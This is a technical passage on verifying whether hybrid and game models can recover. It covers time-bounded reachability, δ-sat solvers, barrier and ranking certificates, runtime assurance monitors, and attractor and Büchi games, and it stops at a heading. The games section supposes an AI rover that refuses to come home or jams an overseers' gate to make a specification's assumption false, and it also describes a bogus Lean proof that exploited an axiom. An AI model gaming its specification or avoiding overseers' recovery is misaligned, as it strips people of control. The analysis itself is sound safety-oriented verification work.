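In a hybrid model, engineers often want to limit time rather than the number of steps. For example, a rover might need to be able to get home within an hour. A time limit does not by itself make the unrolled formula finite, because an automaton can jump after half a second, then after a quarter, then after an eighth, making any number of jumps within one second.

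Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues show in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* that reachability within a fixed time T is decidable for rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, even if variables keep their values when their rates change. This class includes automata with stopwatches, for which reachability without a time limit is undecidable.

The proof shows that if a run reaches the target within time T, then so does a run with a limited number of jumps. The first step is to simplify the automaton so that all variables stay between 0 and 1 and every jump either has no guard or can happen only when certain variables equal 1, which it then resets. A variable that rises at a rate of at most r needs at least 1/r seconds to get from 0 to 1, so guarded jumps can happen only a limited number of times within time T.

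The remaining jumps can be arbitrarily frequent, so the proof cuts the run into pieces of at most 1/(r + 1) seconds and reduces the number of jumps in each piece. If a piece goes round the same loop of modes twice, the new run goes round once and spends the combined time in each mode. For example, delays of 0.1 and 0.05 seconds in the same mode become one delay of 0.15 seconds. Because the total time in each mode stays the same, any variable that the loop does not reset changes by the same total amount. For each variable that the loop does reset, the construction keeps the first and last resets at their original times. The variable cannot exceed 1 between these two resets, because it only rises between resets and rises by less than 1 in such a short piece.

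The resulting limit is large, at 51,229 jumps per unguarded piece for a simplified automaton with two variables, five modes and ten jumps. Because the limit is finite, a verifier can write reachability as a formula with linear conditions on real numbers, which an algorithm can decide using exponential memory. Because the shortened run starts and ends in the same states as the original, the same argument should also limit the number of jumps on the way back, which would make time-bounded recoverability decidable for these simplified automata.

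Brihaye and colleagues prove that reachability within a fixed time is undecidable for rectangular automata whose rates may be positive or negative. It is also undecidable if all rates are positive constants but guards may compare two variables. In both cases, the automaton can simulate the whole run of a two-counter machine within a fixed time.

Both obstacles apply to the rover. An engineer could avoid the negative rate of x on the way back by using separate variables for the total distance driven out and the total driven back. But the guard for being at the charger would then have to check that the two are equal. A general verification method therefore has to limit the number of jumps as well as the time.

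### Solvers that allow a small error

Even with both limits, the unrolled formula may contain sines, exponentials or solutions of differential equations, and no algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved in 2012 that the problem becomes decidable if every variable has a bounded range and the answer may be wrong by a chosen margin δ. The solver dReal implements this method, and dReach applies dReal to hybrid automata by unrolling a given number of jumps into a formula.

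dReal starts with a box that contains all permitted values. It cuts away parts where some condition certainly fails, and splits the box when it can cut no further. This leads to one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution. This answer is exact.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution after every condition has been relaxed by δ. An equation u = 0 becomes |u| ≤ δ, and u ≥ 0 becomes u ≥ −δ. The original formula may still have no solution.

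If the formula describes a path to a bad state, "unsat" proves that no such path exists within the bounds, and a wrong "δ-sat" is only a false alarm. But if the formula describes a way back, a wrong "δ-sat" can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable.

Suppose the rover is at x = 10 with b = 9.995, so it will stop just short of the charger. The verifier looks for a driving time t with x − t = 0 and b − t ≥ 0, and sets δ to 0.01. At t = 10 the first condition holds exactly and the second fails by 0.005, which is within δ, so dReal may return "δ-sat". It may return "δ-sat" for any charge of at least 9.98, although the rover needs 10.

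One remedy is to tighten each requirement by at least the solver's error. Suppose the rover counts as home within 0.5 units of the charger. The verifier can require |x − t| ≤ 0.49 and b − t ≥ 0.01. Relaxing these by 0.01 gives the real requirements, so a "δ-sat" answer proves that the rover can get home. This is harder if the path has several jumps, because the formula then contains equations that link one stage to the next, and equations can't be tightened. The verifier can instead take the path that dReal found and confirm it with an under-approximation.

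Gao, Avigad and Clarke's theorem also covers formulas with both universal and existential quantifiers. For bounded recoverability, it guarantees an algorithm that returns either "the property holds" or "a version of the property with extra margin δ fails". The second result shows that some state has little or no room for error, but it does not prove that a trap exists.

In 2013 Gao, Soonho Kong and Clarke reported that dReal could solve benchmarks with several hundred nonlinear differential equations and variables. Those formulas used only "there exists", or used "for all" only for the time variable, so solving them is closer to finding one way back than to checking that every state has one. In 2018 Kong, Armando Solar-Lezama and Gao extended dReal to formulas with both quantifiers, using a counterexample-guided loop, and tested it on optimisation and control problems.

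### The cost of exactness over the real numbers

If all conditions are polynomial, the problem can in principle be solved exactly, and recent work has narrowed down its complexity. For a fixed number of steps k, bounded recoverability fails if there is a reachable state from which every k-step path misses R. This condition is an existential–universal sentence about real numbers.

Recoverability has the same logical form as a problem in geometry. A system is recoverable if every reachable state has a way back, and the Hausdorff distance between two sets is small if every point of each set has a point of the other nearby. Jungeblut, Kleist and Miltzow (2023), in *The Complexity of the Hausdorff Distance*, prove that comparing this distance with a threshold is complete for a class of for-all–exists sentences about real numbers, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Limiting the range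 of the variables, as most world models do, does not generally make such problems easier. Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022), in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals*, show that completeness for such classes still holds when the quantifiers range over bounded sets.

Algorithms from the 1990s can decide sentences with a fixed number of quantifier alternations in polynomial space (PSPACE). A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) places existential–universal sentences in the counting hierarchy, which lies within PSPACE. This hierarchy contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve using nested tests of whether more than half of all candidates meet a condition. The result improves the theoretical upper bound, but the problem is still NP-hard, so the result does not imply that a fast solver exists.

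### What changed for SAT in 2026

If all variables are Boolean, finding one way back amounts to solving a SAT problem. In the standard version, 3-SAT, every clause in a list must be true, and each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains how an algorithm from 1985 reduces this to about 1.618<sup>n</sup>. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, is the conjecture that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps.

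The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's internal model had independently found an algorithm ten days earlier, which the company published in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have computer-checked proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an 18-page elementary proof in November.

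According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

> 2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>.

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it would still be about 0.97n for a million variables.

The algorithm is of no practical use for unrolled formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that the version achieving the stated bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The simpler version in the main text needs even larger inputs to do better than exhaustive search. Existing SAT solvers remain much faster on formulas that fit in a computer's memory.

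Encoding the problem as a formula can also easily cancel the theoretical gain. If a state has n bits but the rule for one step needs n² auxiliary variables, an algorithm slightly faster than exponential in n² is still far slower than trying all 2<sup>n</sup> states. For the same reason, Computational Complexity notes, the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm also takes only formulas with a single kind of quantifier, so it does not directly solve the formula for recoverability from all states within m steps.

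Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis are no longer justified, although some may still be true. For example, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm for finding k mutually connected points in a network is much better than trying all groups of k.

The hardness results for recoverability do not depend on the hypothesis. Deciding whether a way back of at most k steps exists is still NP-complete, and checking AG EF R for interacting components is still PSPACE-complete. These results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P differs from NP or from PSPACE, respectively, and the refutation does not settle whether P equals NP. The Ackermann lower bound for Petri nets and the undecidability of recoverability for general hybrid models do not depend on any unproved assumption.

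## Supplying a recovery policy and checking a certificate

An engineer can supply a recovery policy, a fixed rule that specifies the action to take in each state to return to R. The verifier then checks whether every run under this policy reaches R, instead of searching for ways back itself.

This claim is stronger than EF R. If every run under the policy returns, then some path returns, so EF R holds wherever the policy works. The policy must always select a move that the system can make. Otherwise it may have no runs, and the claim that every run returns would be true without showing that the system can recover.

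The stronger claim is also easier to check, because over-approximation is sound for claims about all runs. If a policy works on every run of the over-approximated model, it also works on every run of the original, though the extra behaviour can make a working policy appear to fail.

### Driving home at an uncertain speed

Suppose the rover's policy is to drive straight home, and rough ground makes its speed v vary unpredictably between 0.9 and 1:

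> ẋ = −v, ḃ = −1, with 0.9 ≤ v ≤ 1.

Two facts prove that the policy works from every state with b ≥ x/0.9:

- The quantity b − x/0.9 never decreases, because its rate of change is v/0.9 − 1, which is at least 0.
- The distance x falls at a rate of at least 0.9.

Because b − x/0.9 never decreases, b stays at or above x/0.9, so the battery cannot run out while x is positive. The rover arrives within x/0.9 seconds because x falls at a rate of at least 0.9. The verifier can establish both facts without computing any paths.

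The proof still works if the model allows speeds up to 1.2, because it uses only the lower limit on speed. In the section on under-approximation, the verifier that searched for a single path accepted a trap with the same top speed.

To prove AG EF R, the verifier must also show that the rover never leaves the region b ≥ x/0.9 in normal operation. For the rover that turns back as soon as b = x + 2, x is at most 9 and b is at least x + 2 on the way out, so b − x/0.9 is at least 2 − x/9, which is at least 1. This margin cannot shrink on the way home, so the rover always arrives with at least 1 unit of charge. Both parts of the proof are claims about all runs, so the verifier no longer needs an under-approximation.

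Requiring the policy to use only what the rover can observe also rules out ways back that depend on hidden facts, such as whether the charger is to the east or west.

A failed check doesn't show that recovery is impossible, because a different policy might work. For example, a policy of driving home at half speed needs b ≥ 2x, so it fails from x = 5, b = 8, although a rover that drives at speed 1 would get home with 3 units to spare. To show that a state is a trap, the verifier has to rule out every policy.

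### Barrier, Lyapunov and ranking functions

The two facts about the rover form a certificate because a verifier can check them state by state, and together they prove a claim about whole runs. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) collects certificates for systems of the form ẋ = f(x), where f already includes the controller. The barrier and Lyapunov conditions below come from that paper. A dot means the rate of change along a run, so Ḃ is the gradient of B multiplied by f.

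| Certificate | Conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 in every starting state; B > 0 in every unsafe state; Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0 | No run enters an unsafe state |
| Lyapunov function V | V = 0 at a rest point; V > 0 and V̇ < 0 everywhere else in a region V ≤ β that contains all starting states | Every run approaches the rest point |
| Ranking function r | r ≥ 0; ṙ ≤ −ε outside R, for some fixed ε > 0 | Every run reaches R, and takes at most r/ε seconds from a state with value r |

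A barrier function works because a run could only reach an unsafe state by crossing B = 0 while B was rising. The inequality Ḃ < 0 where B = 0 has to be strict. For example, if a point moves right at speed 1 and B = x³, then Ḃ = 3x² is 0 at x = 0, but the point still crosses from negative to positive B. The rover's function B = x/0.9 − b does not satisfy this strict inequality, because Ḃ is 0 when the speed is exactly 0.9. But it satisfies Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere, which is also sufficient.

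A Lyapunov function may not prove that a run ever reaches R. Suppose a rover drives toward its charger at a speed, in units per second, that is always a tenth of its remaining distance. It gets closer forever without reaching the charger at x = 0, even though V = x² meets all the Lyapunov conditions. V therefore proves recovery if R includes some space around the charger, but not if R is the charger itself. A ranking function proves arrival by requiring a minimum rate of decrease. In a model with separate steps, it can be a whole number that falls at every step.

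The rover's certificate combines a barrier function with the ranking function r = x, for which ε is 0.9. The ranking function is not enough by itself, because x stops falling if the battery runs out. The barrier function proves that the battery never runs out.

Control engineers call this combined task "reach while avoid". The tool *Fossil 2.0* (2023) can certify this task, among others, and can also construct a neural network controller. For systems with random disturbances, *VeRecycle* (2025) describes certificates that prove a given policy reaches its target safely with at least a chosen probability.

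### How programs find certificates

One way to find a certificate is to fix the form of the function, for example a polynomial of a certain degree, and let an optimiser find the coefficients. With the sums of squares from the section on under-approximation, the matrix in this problem has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows for n variables and squares of degree-d polynomials. With 12 variables, that is 91 rows when d is 2 and 18,564 when d is 6.

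Edwards and colleagues call such methods "numerically sensitive and generally unsound". The optimiser works with rounded numbers, so the identity it returns may hold only approximately, and a function that should never be negative may dip slightly below zero. They use neural networks as candidates instead and leave the proof to an SMT solver:

1. Train a network on sample states until it meets the conditions there.
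2. Ask the solver for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again.
4. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

The small error that the solver dReal allows is harmless here, because a wrong "δ-sat" only leads to another round of training. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) covers reach-while-avoid tasks for controllers trained by trial and error.

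A language model can also propose the certificate. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests this for barrier functions and uses an SMT solver to check the proposals. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a second checker, the proof assistant Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small core program, verifies every step.

In one of their examples, a point moves in a plane according to an equation that includes a cosine. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay more than 1 unit away from (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and a barrier function that is 0 on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. This left four conditions to prove:

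- The controller never exceeds its limits.
- Every starting state lies inside the circle.
- Every unsafe state lies outside it.
- On the circle, the controlled point always moves inwards.

SMT solvers proved the first three conditions. For the last one, the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds, so the system passed the condition to an AI agent that writes Lean proofs, which succeeded on its third attempt. The proof shows that 1 − x₁² − x₂² rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The controller contributes at least 1 to this rate, another term subtracts at most 0.7, and the term with the cosine is never negative.

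The method verified 81 of 105 systems (77%), compared with 60% when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. SMT solvers alone could not settle 22 of the 81 certificates. The 24 unverified systems may still have certificates that the search missed.

The benchmark also shows that most published test systems are small. Cao and colleagues gathered 233 entries from earlier work and reduced them to 80 distinct systems, of which only seven had five or more variables. They then added larger systems, raising the number with five or more variables to 25. None of the benchmark's four tasks is to reach a set R by a deadline. The closest is to prove that every run from a given region converges to a rest point.

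### Certificates that include the policy

For programs, a solver can search for the policy and the certificate together. The previous section used an invariant J to remove the limit on exposure depth, but it still needed a limit k on the length of the way back. A ranking function r, which assigns a whole number of at least 0 to each state in J, makes k unnecessary. The verifier still checks that J is an invariant, but the condition for the way back becomes:

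> J(s) ∧ ¬R(s) → ∃t: T(s, t) ∧ r(t) < r(s)

From every state in J outside R, some step lowers r and stays in J. Since r cannot fall forever, the system can reach R by taking such steps. If AG EF R holds, a suitable J and r exist, because J can be the set of reachable states and r the length of the shortest path to R.

*Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving* (Beyene, Popeea and Rybalchenko, 2016) generates conditions of this kind automatically from a program and a formula. The conditions are existential Horn clauses with the invariant and the ranking as unknowns. The solver handles "there exists" by guessing a rule that picks the next state t for each state s, which amounts to a recovery policy. The remaining conditions contain only "for all". If they have no solution, the solver uses the contradiction to exclude that guess and tries another. The user has to supply a template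 for the rule, although in the paper's experiments the program provided one.

Their worked example is a program whose counter w can start at any whole number. The first loop keeps adding 1 to w, but while w is at most 5, an unpredictable input may end the loop early. The second loop lowers w to 2 if it is higher, and then the program starts again. The property is that w ≥ 1 is always reachable. Some runs never reach it, because w stays at 0 if it starts there and the input always ends the first loop at once. But a policy of never ending that loop early raises w by 1 on each pass, so 1 − w falls until w reaches 1.

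The solver proved AG EF properties of a 43-line fragment of Windows and a 70-line fragment of PostgreSQL in 0.3 seconds each. For a 370-line Windows fragment, it proved in 0.7 seconds that q can be reached whenever p holds. Larger programs may be much harder, since solving these clauses is undecidable in general.

*CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (Carelli and Grumberg, 2024) extends the approach to a richer logic and to programs with missing conditions or assignments. An engineer could therefore leave part of a recovery routine blank and let the solver fill it in. Carelli and Grumberg prove that the clauses have a solution whenever the program has the property. However, the solution may be a set of states that no formula in the solver's logic can describe, so the solver may be unable to express a certificate even when the property is true.

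### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance applies the fixed-policy idea while a system is running. A complex, unverified controller, such as a neural network, operates the system in normal conditions. A monitor regularly checks how close the system is to danger and switches to a simpler, trusted backup controller when necessary. The verifier only has to analyse the monitor and the backup controller.

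The rover could use "drive straight home" as its backup policy. If it drives outwards at speed 1, b − x/0.9 falls by about 2.11 per second. A monitor that checks once per second must therefore switch to the backup whenever this quantity is below 2.12. If it checks ten times per second, a threshold of 0.212 is enough. Checking more often lets the rover travel further but requires faster sensors and computers.

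*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* divides a vehicle's situations into four levels, "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The backup controller takes over at "safe" and must bring the vehicle back to "safer" within t checks without passing through "bad". The paper proves that a verifier only has to examine a single recovery period if the checks are frequent enough that the monitor cannot miss a "bad" situation, and if the vehicle cannot skip the "safe" level on its way to a more dangerous one. Any longer run then consists of normal periods, which are harmless, and recovery periods, which the proof covers.

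In the experiments, the monitor checked every 0.1 seconds. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the tool proved in 621 seconds that the backup controller always recovers within five checks, and found in 27 seconds that four are not enough. The controller still succeeded with errors of up to 12.5% of the distance in the pedestrian's measured position, but not with errors of up to 33%. An earlier definition of "safer" had failed because it did not cover a car creeping forward half a metre from the crossing.

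A second scenario shows that recovery may be possible even when one policy fails. A car follows another that may brake at up to 5 m/s². A cautious backup controller failed to recover within two, three or four checks, but one that always braked as hard as possible recovered within two. The tool proved this in 38 seconds. It could not prove within an hour that the monitor checked often enough, so the result covers only one recovery period.

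### Exploring where return is likely

A rover on unknown terrain may have no policy that is certain to get it home. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* therefore sets a minimum probability of return, δ. The rover follows an exploration policy until it is recalled at a random time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy gets the rover home with probability at least δ under its belief about the terrain.

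Even deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof uses a row of walls between the rover and its home, one for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. Each wall has three gates, and whether a gate is open depends on the unknown value of a Boolean variable. The same variable may control gates in several walls. The rover has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment opens a gate in every wall, which means the formula has a solution.

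The tractable version replaces the unknown terrain with an average one and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the only way home is a passage that is open with probability 0.9 and otherwise blocked for good. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, so a rover that keeps trying gets home with probability 1. This estimate is too optimistic because a blocked passage stays blocked. The penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per attempt, and the rover makes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.2. This lowers the estimate to 0.8, safely below the true probability of 0.9.

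With this estimate, the planning problem splits into two problems that standard methods can solve. The planner first finds the best return policy, then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return at δ or higher.

In a simulation of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars with 5,000 grid squares, planning each step took 5 to 11 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds without the safety constraint. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with δ = 0.98 learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the unconstrained rover, and one with δ = 0.7 learned about eleven times as much. No exploration policy could meet δ = 1.

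### What AI-written proofs change

Some certificates may be too long for people to write, but AI agents are making this less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that its AI model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Dozens of agents working in parallel produced 13 million lines, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

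Both projects started from proofs that mathematicians had already published, although Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record and prove one new result. A new world model has no such proof. That may not be decisive, since, according to Anthropic's account, recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics, unlike the Fermat project. *LLM2Cert* is closer to the task of certifying a world model, but its systems are far smaller than a model of the outside world would be.

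People still have to state the right theorem. According to a technical account by Anthropic, the only Lean that humans wrote for the Fermat proof was the one-line statement of the theorem. A recoverability theorem would have to include the whole world model, the recovery set and the permitted behaviour. If any of these is wrong, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

The checking process can also have gaps. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. It exploited a function for cutting up text that returned an empty string under its logical definition but the whole text when compiled. Anything could be proved from this contradiction. Lean's kernel was sound, but the proof used an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code. Lean can list the axioms behind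 a theorem, which exposes the trick, and Cao and colleagues' system rejects any proof that uses a non-standard axiom.

Faster search does not help if there is no certificate to find. Suppose the rover's speed can drop to 0.9. The careful rover keeps only b ≥ x, so it may be 10 units from the charger with 10 units of charge and then need 11.1 to get home. Driving home can therefore fail, and no AI system can prove that it always works. In other cases the property is true but has no proof in the verifier's proof system, and the search may run forever without revealing this. It can then be better to change the system being verified than to keep searching. Making the rover turn back at b = x + 2 reduces its range by one unit, and the proof that it always gets home takes a few lines.

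## Recovery against an adversarial environment

If one recovery policy fails against the wind, another may still succeed. To find out whether any policy works, a verifier has to treat recovery as a game between the agent trying to recover and its environment.

Suppose the battery rover drives at up to 1 unit per second, and a wind can push it either way at up to 0.5 units per second. The charge it needs to get home depends on the wind.

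| Wind on the way home | Net speed | Charge needed at distance x | At x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tailwind | 1.5 | x/1.5 | 4 |
| None | 1 | x | 6 |
| Steady headwind | 0.5 | 2x | 12 |

The rover is certain to get home only if b ≥ 2x. On a straight trip out in still air, it must now turn round at a distance of about 6.7 instead of 10.

EF R also holds where the rover can get home only with a tailwind, so the recovery region grows to b ≥ x/1.5. At x = 6 and b = 5, EF R holds, although the rover would run out of charge before reaching home even in still air.

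Checking AG EF R on the whole model can expose this mistake, because a headwind may lead from that state to an empty battery, which is a trap. The check does not expose the mistake if nothing can run out. Suppose the rover has unlimited solar power and is in a gully where the wind can reach 1.2. AG EF R holds there because the wind could drop at any time, but enforced recoverability fails because the wind could also hold the rover back forever.

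### Whose moves count

The answer also depends on who is trying to recover. In the following game, an AI system drives the rover, human overseers operate a gate, and the wind determines what happens on loose ground. R contains only Home.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Home | AI system | Home, Plain |
| Plain | AI system | Home, Slope, Ridge |
| Slope | Wind | Plain, Gate |
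| Gate | Overseers | Home, Gate |
| Ridge | AI system | Slope, Dune |
| Dune | Wind | Ridge, Crater |
| Crater | Nobody | Crater |

The next table shows where return is certain, depending on whose moves count as recovery moves. Everyone else counts as an opponent.

| Recovering party | States with a guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| AI system alone | Home, Plain |
| Overseers alone | Home, Gate |
| AI system and overseers together | Home, Plain, Slope, Gate, Ridge |
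| Everyone, including the wind (EF R) | All except Crater |

An AI system that never drives from Ridge to Dune can reach the five states in the third row, so the system is recoverable if the AI system and its overseers cooperate. It is not recoverable if the overseers might never open the gate. It is also not recoverable if the AI system might refuse to come home, because the rover could then move between Plain and Slope forever.

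A specification meant to protect against a faulty or uncooperative AI system should therefore count only the overseers' moves. If it also counts the AI system's moves, the proof shows only that the AI system could return, and the overseers must trust it to do so.

### The controllable predecessor and the attractor

The backward search for EF R adds every state that has an arrow into the current set. In a game, the search has to distinguish between the players. The controllable predecessor of a set Y, written CPre(Y), contains:

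- every state where the recovering party moves and *at least one* next state is in Y;
- every state where an opponent moves and *all* next states are in Y.

The attractor of R is the smallest set Y with Y = R ∪ CPre(Y). It contains exactly the states from which the recovering party can force a return. If the AI system and the overseers cooperate, the calculation runs as follows:

| Round | States added | Reason |
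|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home | It is in R |
| 1 | Plain, Gate | The AI system can drive home; the overseers can open the gate |
| 2 | Slope | The wind can lead only to Plain or Gate |
| 3 | Ridge | The AI system can drive to Slope |
| 4 | None | From Dune, the wind may lead to Crater |

The rounds also give the recovering party a strategy, which is to always move to a state from an earlier round. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that this strategy is positional, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

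From any state outside the attractor, the opponents can always prevent recovery. When they move, they can choose at least one next state that is also outside, and when the recovering party moves, every next state is outside. Failing the attractor test therefore rules out every recovery policy, whereas a failed check of one policy rules out only that policy.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026) point out in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that an attractor takes linear time to compute. For each opponent state, a program can store the number of arrows that lead outside the current set. Slope's count starts at two, falls to one when Plain joins the set, and falls to zero when Gate joins, so Slope then joins too. The program handles each arrow only once.

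### Returning again and again

The attractor guarantees one return, but the system may then lose the ability to return again. Suppose the game has an extra state, Shelter, which also counts as recovered. The AI system can drive the rover there from Ridge, and the wind may then leave it in place or blow it onto Dune. The attractor strategy now sends the rover from Ridge to Shelter because that is the quickest return, but the wind can then carry it to Dune and on to Crater.

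The recovering party really needs to be able to visit R infinitely often. A game with this goal is called a Büchi game, after the logician Julius Richard Büchi. The states from which the recovering party can win it form the largest set Z with

> Z = Attr(R ∩ CPre(Z)),

where Attr(T) is the attractor of T. The condition means that the party can force a visit to a state in R from which it can still keep the game inside Z. For the game with Shelter, the calculation takes three rounds:

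1. Start with Z as the set of all states. The attractor of Home and Shelter contains everything except Dune and Crater, and becomes the new Z.
2. Shelter is no longer in CPre(Z), because the wind may lead from there to Dune. The new target is Home alone, and its attractor is Home, Plain, Gate, Slope and Ridge.
3. Home can stay in this set, so nothing changes and the calculation ends.

Ridge is still in the winning region, but the strategy there has changed from driving to Shelter to driving to Slope.

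AG EF R also combines a smallest and a largest fixed point, but a verifier can finish computing the recovery region before it starts the outer computation. In a Büchi game, it has to recompute the attractor whenever the target shrinks. The target loses at least one state before each recomputation, so the number of attractor computations is at most one more than the number of states in R.

The winning region directly gives a controller that forbids every move of the recovering party that leaves the region, here the moves from Ridge to Dune and to Shelter. The opponents have no moves out of the region, and the recovering party always has at least one move that stays inside. The rover is otherwise free to explore, and enforced recoverability holds for as long as it runs. If the rover also has to come back regularly, the controller must switch to the attractor strategy from time to time.

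### What it costs to solve the game

For a model described by its components, deciding whether a party can force a return is EXPTIME-complete, while checking AG EF R is PSPACE-complete. The difference arises because a strategy must handle every possible reply, whereas a path is a single sequence of states. In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved that computations that alternate between two players and use polynomial memory can solve exactly the problems solvable in exponential time. These games provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The complexity also rises from PSPACE to EXPTIME for timed automata.

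More complicated goals take more computation. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs. LTL can express the requirement that every run under a given controller visits R infinitely often, but it cannot express AG EF R.

| Problem | Cost |
|---|---|
| Force one return, explicit graph | Linear time |
| Return again and again, explicit graph | Polynomial time |
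| Either of these, component description | EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) goals | Polynomial in the number of joint states, so exponential in the number of variables |
| General LTL goals | 2EXPTIME-complete |

2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. An LTL formula of length k can require an automaton with about 2<sup>k</sup> states to recognise the runs that satisfy it. To use this automaton in a game, a program usually has to make it deterministic, which can increase the number of states exponentially again. Calude, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite a translation that turns an automaton with n states into one with as many as 2 · n<sup>n</sup> · n! states. This bound is 750,000 states for n = 5 and about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> for n = 10.

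GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1") avoids this by restricting goals to the form "if certain assumptions about the environment hold infinitely often, then certain guarantees must too". In the game above, the AI system alone cannot force a return from Gate, but it can meet the weaker goal "if the rover is away from Gate infinitely often, it is at Home infinitely often", because under that assumption the overseers always open the gate eventually. Solving such a game requires computing three nested fixed points.

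An AI system can sometimes satisfy a formula of this kind by making its assumption false. If the system could jam the gate shut with the rover behind it, the formula would be true even though the rover never returned. An engineer has to check that the system cannot cause its own assumptions to fail.

All these complexity results also assume that the recovering party can see the current state. If it sees only part of the state, its strategy must track every state the system might be in. Deciding whether it can force a return is then EXPTIME-complete, even on an explicit graph.

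A tool may still solve a game without building the whole graph. *Directed Controller Synthesis of Discrete Event Systems* (Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) describes a search that generates joint states only as it needs them. When it is the controller's move, the search tries the most promising action first, because one working action is enough. Every environment action has to lead to the goal, so the search tries the least promising of these first to find failures early. If both could move, the search assumes the environment moves first, because a controller must not depend on acting before the environment does.

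To estimate which actions are promising, the tool solves a simplified problem in which a component that enters a new state also remains in its old ones. The set of states can then only grow, so solving the problem for ten grid rovers with 441 states each takes at most 4,410 steps, although the rovers have 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joint states. If the estimates are misleading, the search may still visit every joint state, and it then takes longer than a search without them.

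### Parity and mean-payoff games

The deterministic automata for LTL goals lead to parity games. Each state has a number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even or odd. A Büchi game is the special case in which states in R have the number 2 and all others have 1.

Before 2017, the fastest deterministic algorithm for parity games took about n<sup>√n</sup> steps for n states. Calude and colleagues reduced this to about n<sup>log m + 6</sup>, where m is the number of different values the states can have. This is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Their method looks for a loop whose largest value favours one of the players. A simple way to find one is to remember the last 2n + 1 states. For a game with a million states, that means remembering about two million states, whereas their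 algorithm keeps 23 numbers for each player. Each number records whether the run has contained a sequence of a certain length that favours the player. Short sequences combine into longer ones until one is so long that it must contain a loop.

In a mean-payoff game, each transition has a number, such as the charge a rover gains or loses, and the players compete over the long-run average. If the rover can keep the average at 0 or above, a large enough battery lets it run forever. This is because an optimal positional strategy never enters a loop that loses charge overall, which limits the total loss at any time.

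The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games from October 2026. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reached similar results by a different method, which also covers games with random moves. For games without random moves, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) improved on both in November. Its algorithm takes a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the size of the graph, however large the payoffs are. The algorithm keeps one strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. Every round at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees, and the gap must be exactly zero after at most polynomially many halvings.

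Parity games translate efficiently into mean-payoff games, so they have a polynomial-time algorithm too. With k random states, Lu and colleagues' method takes about N<sup>O(2<sup>k</sup>)</sup> steps for a graph of size N, which is polynomial only if k is fixed. Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026).

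All these algorithms take a graph as their input, and their running times grow with its size. State explosion therefore remains the main obstacle.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

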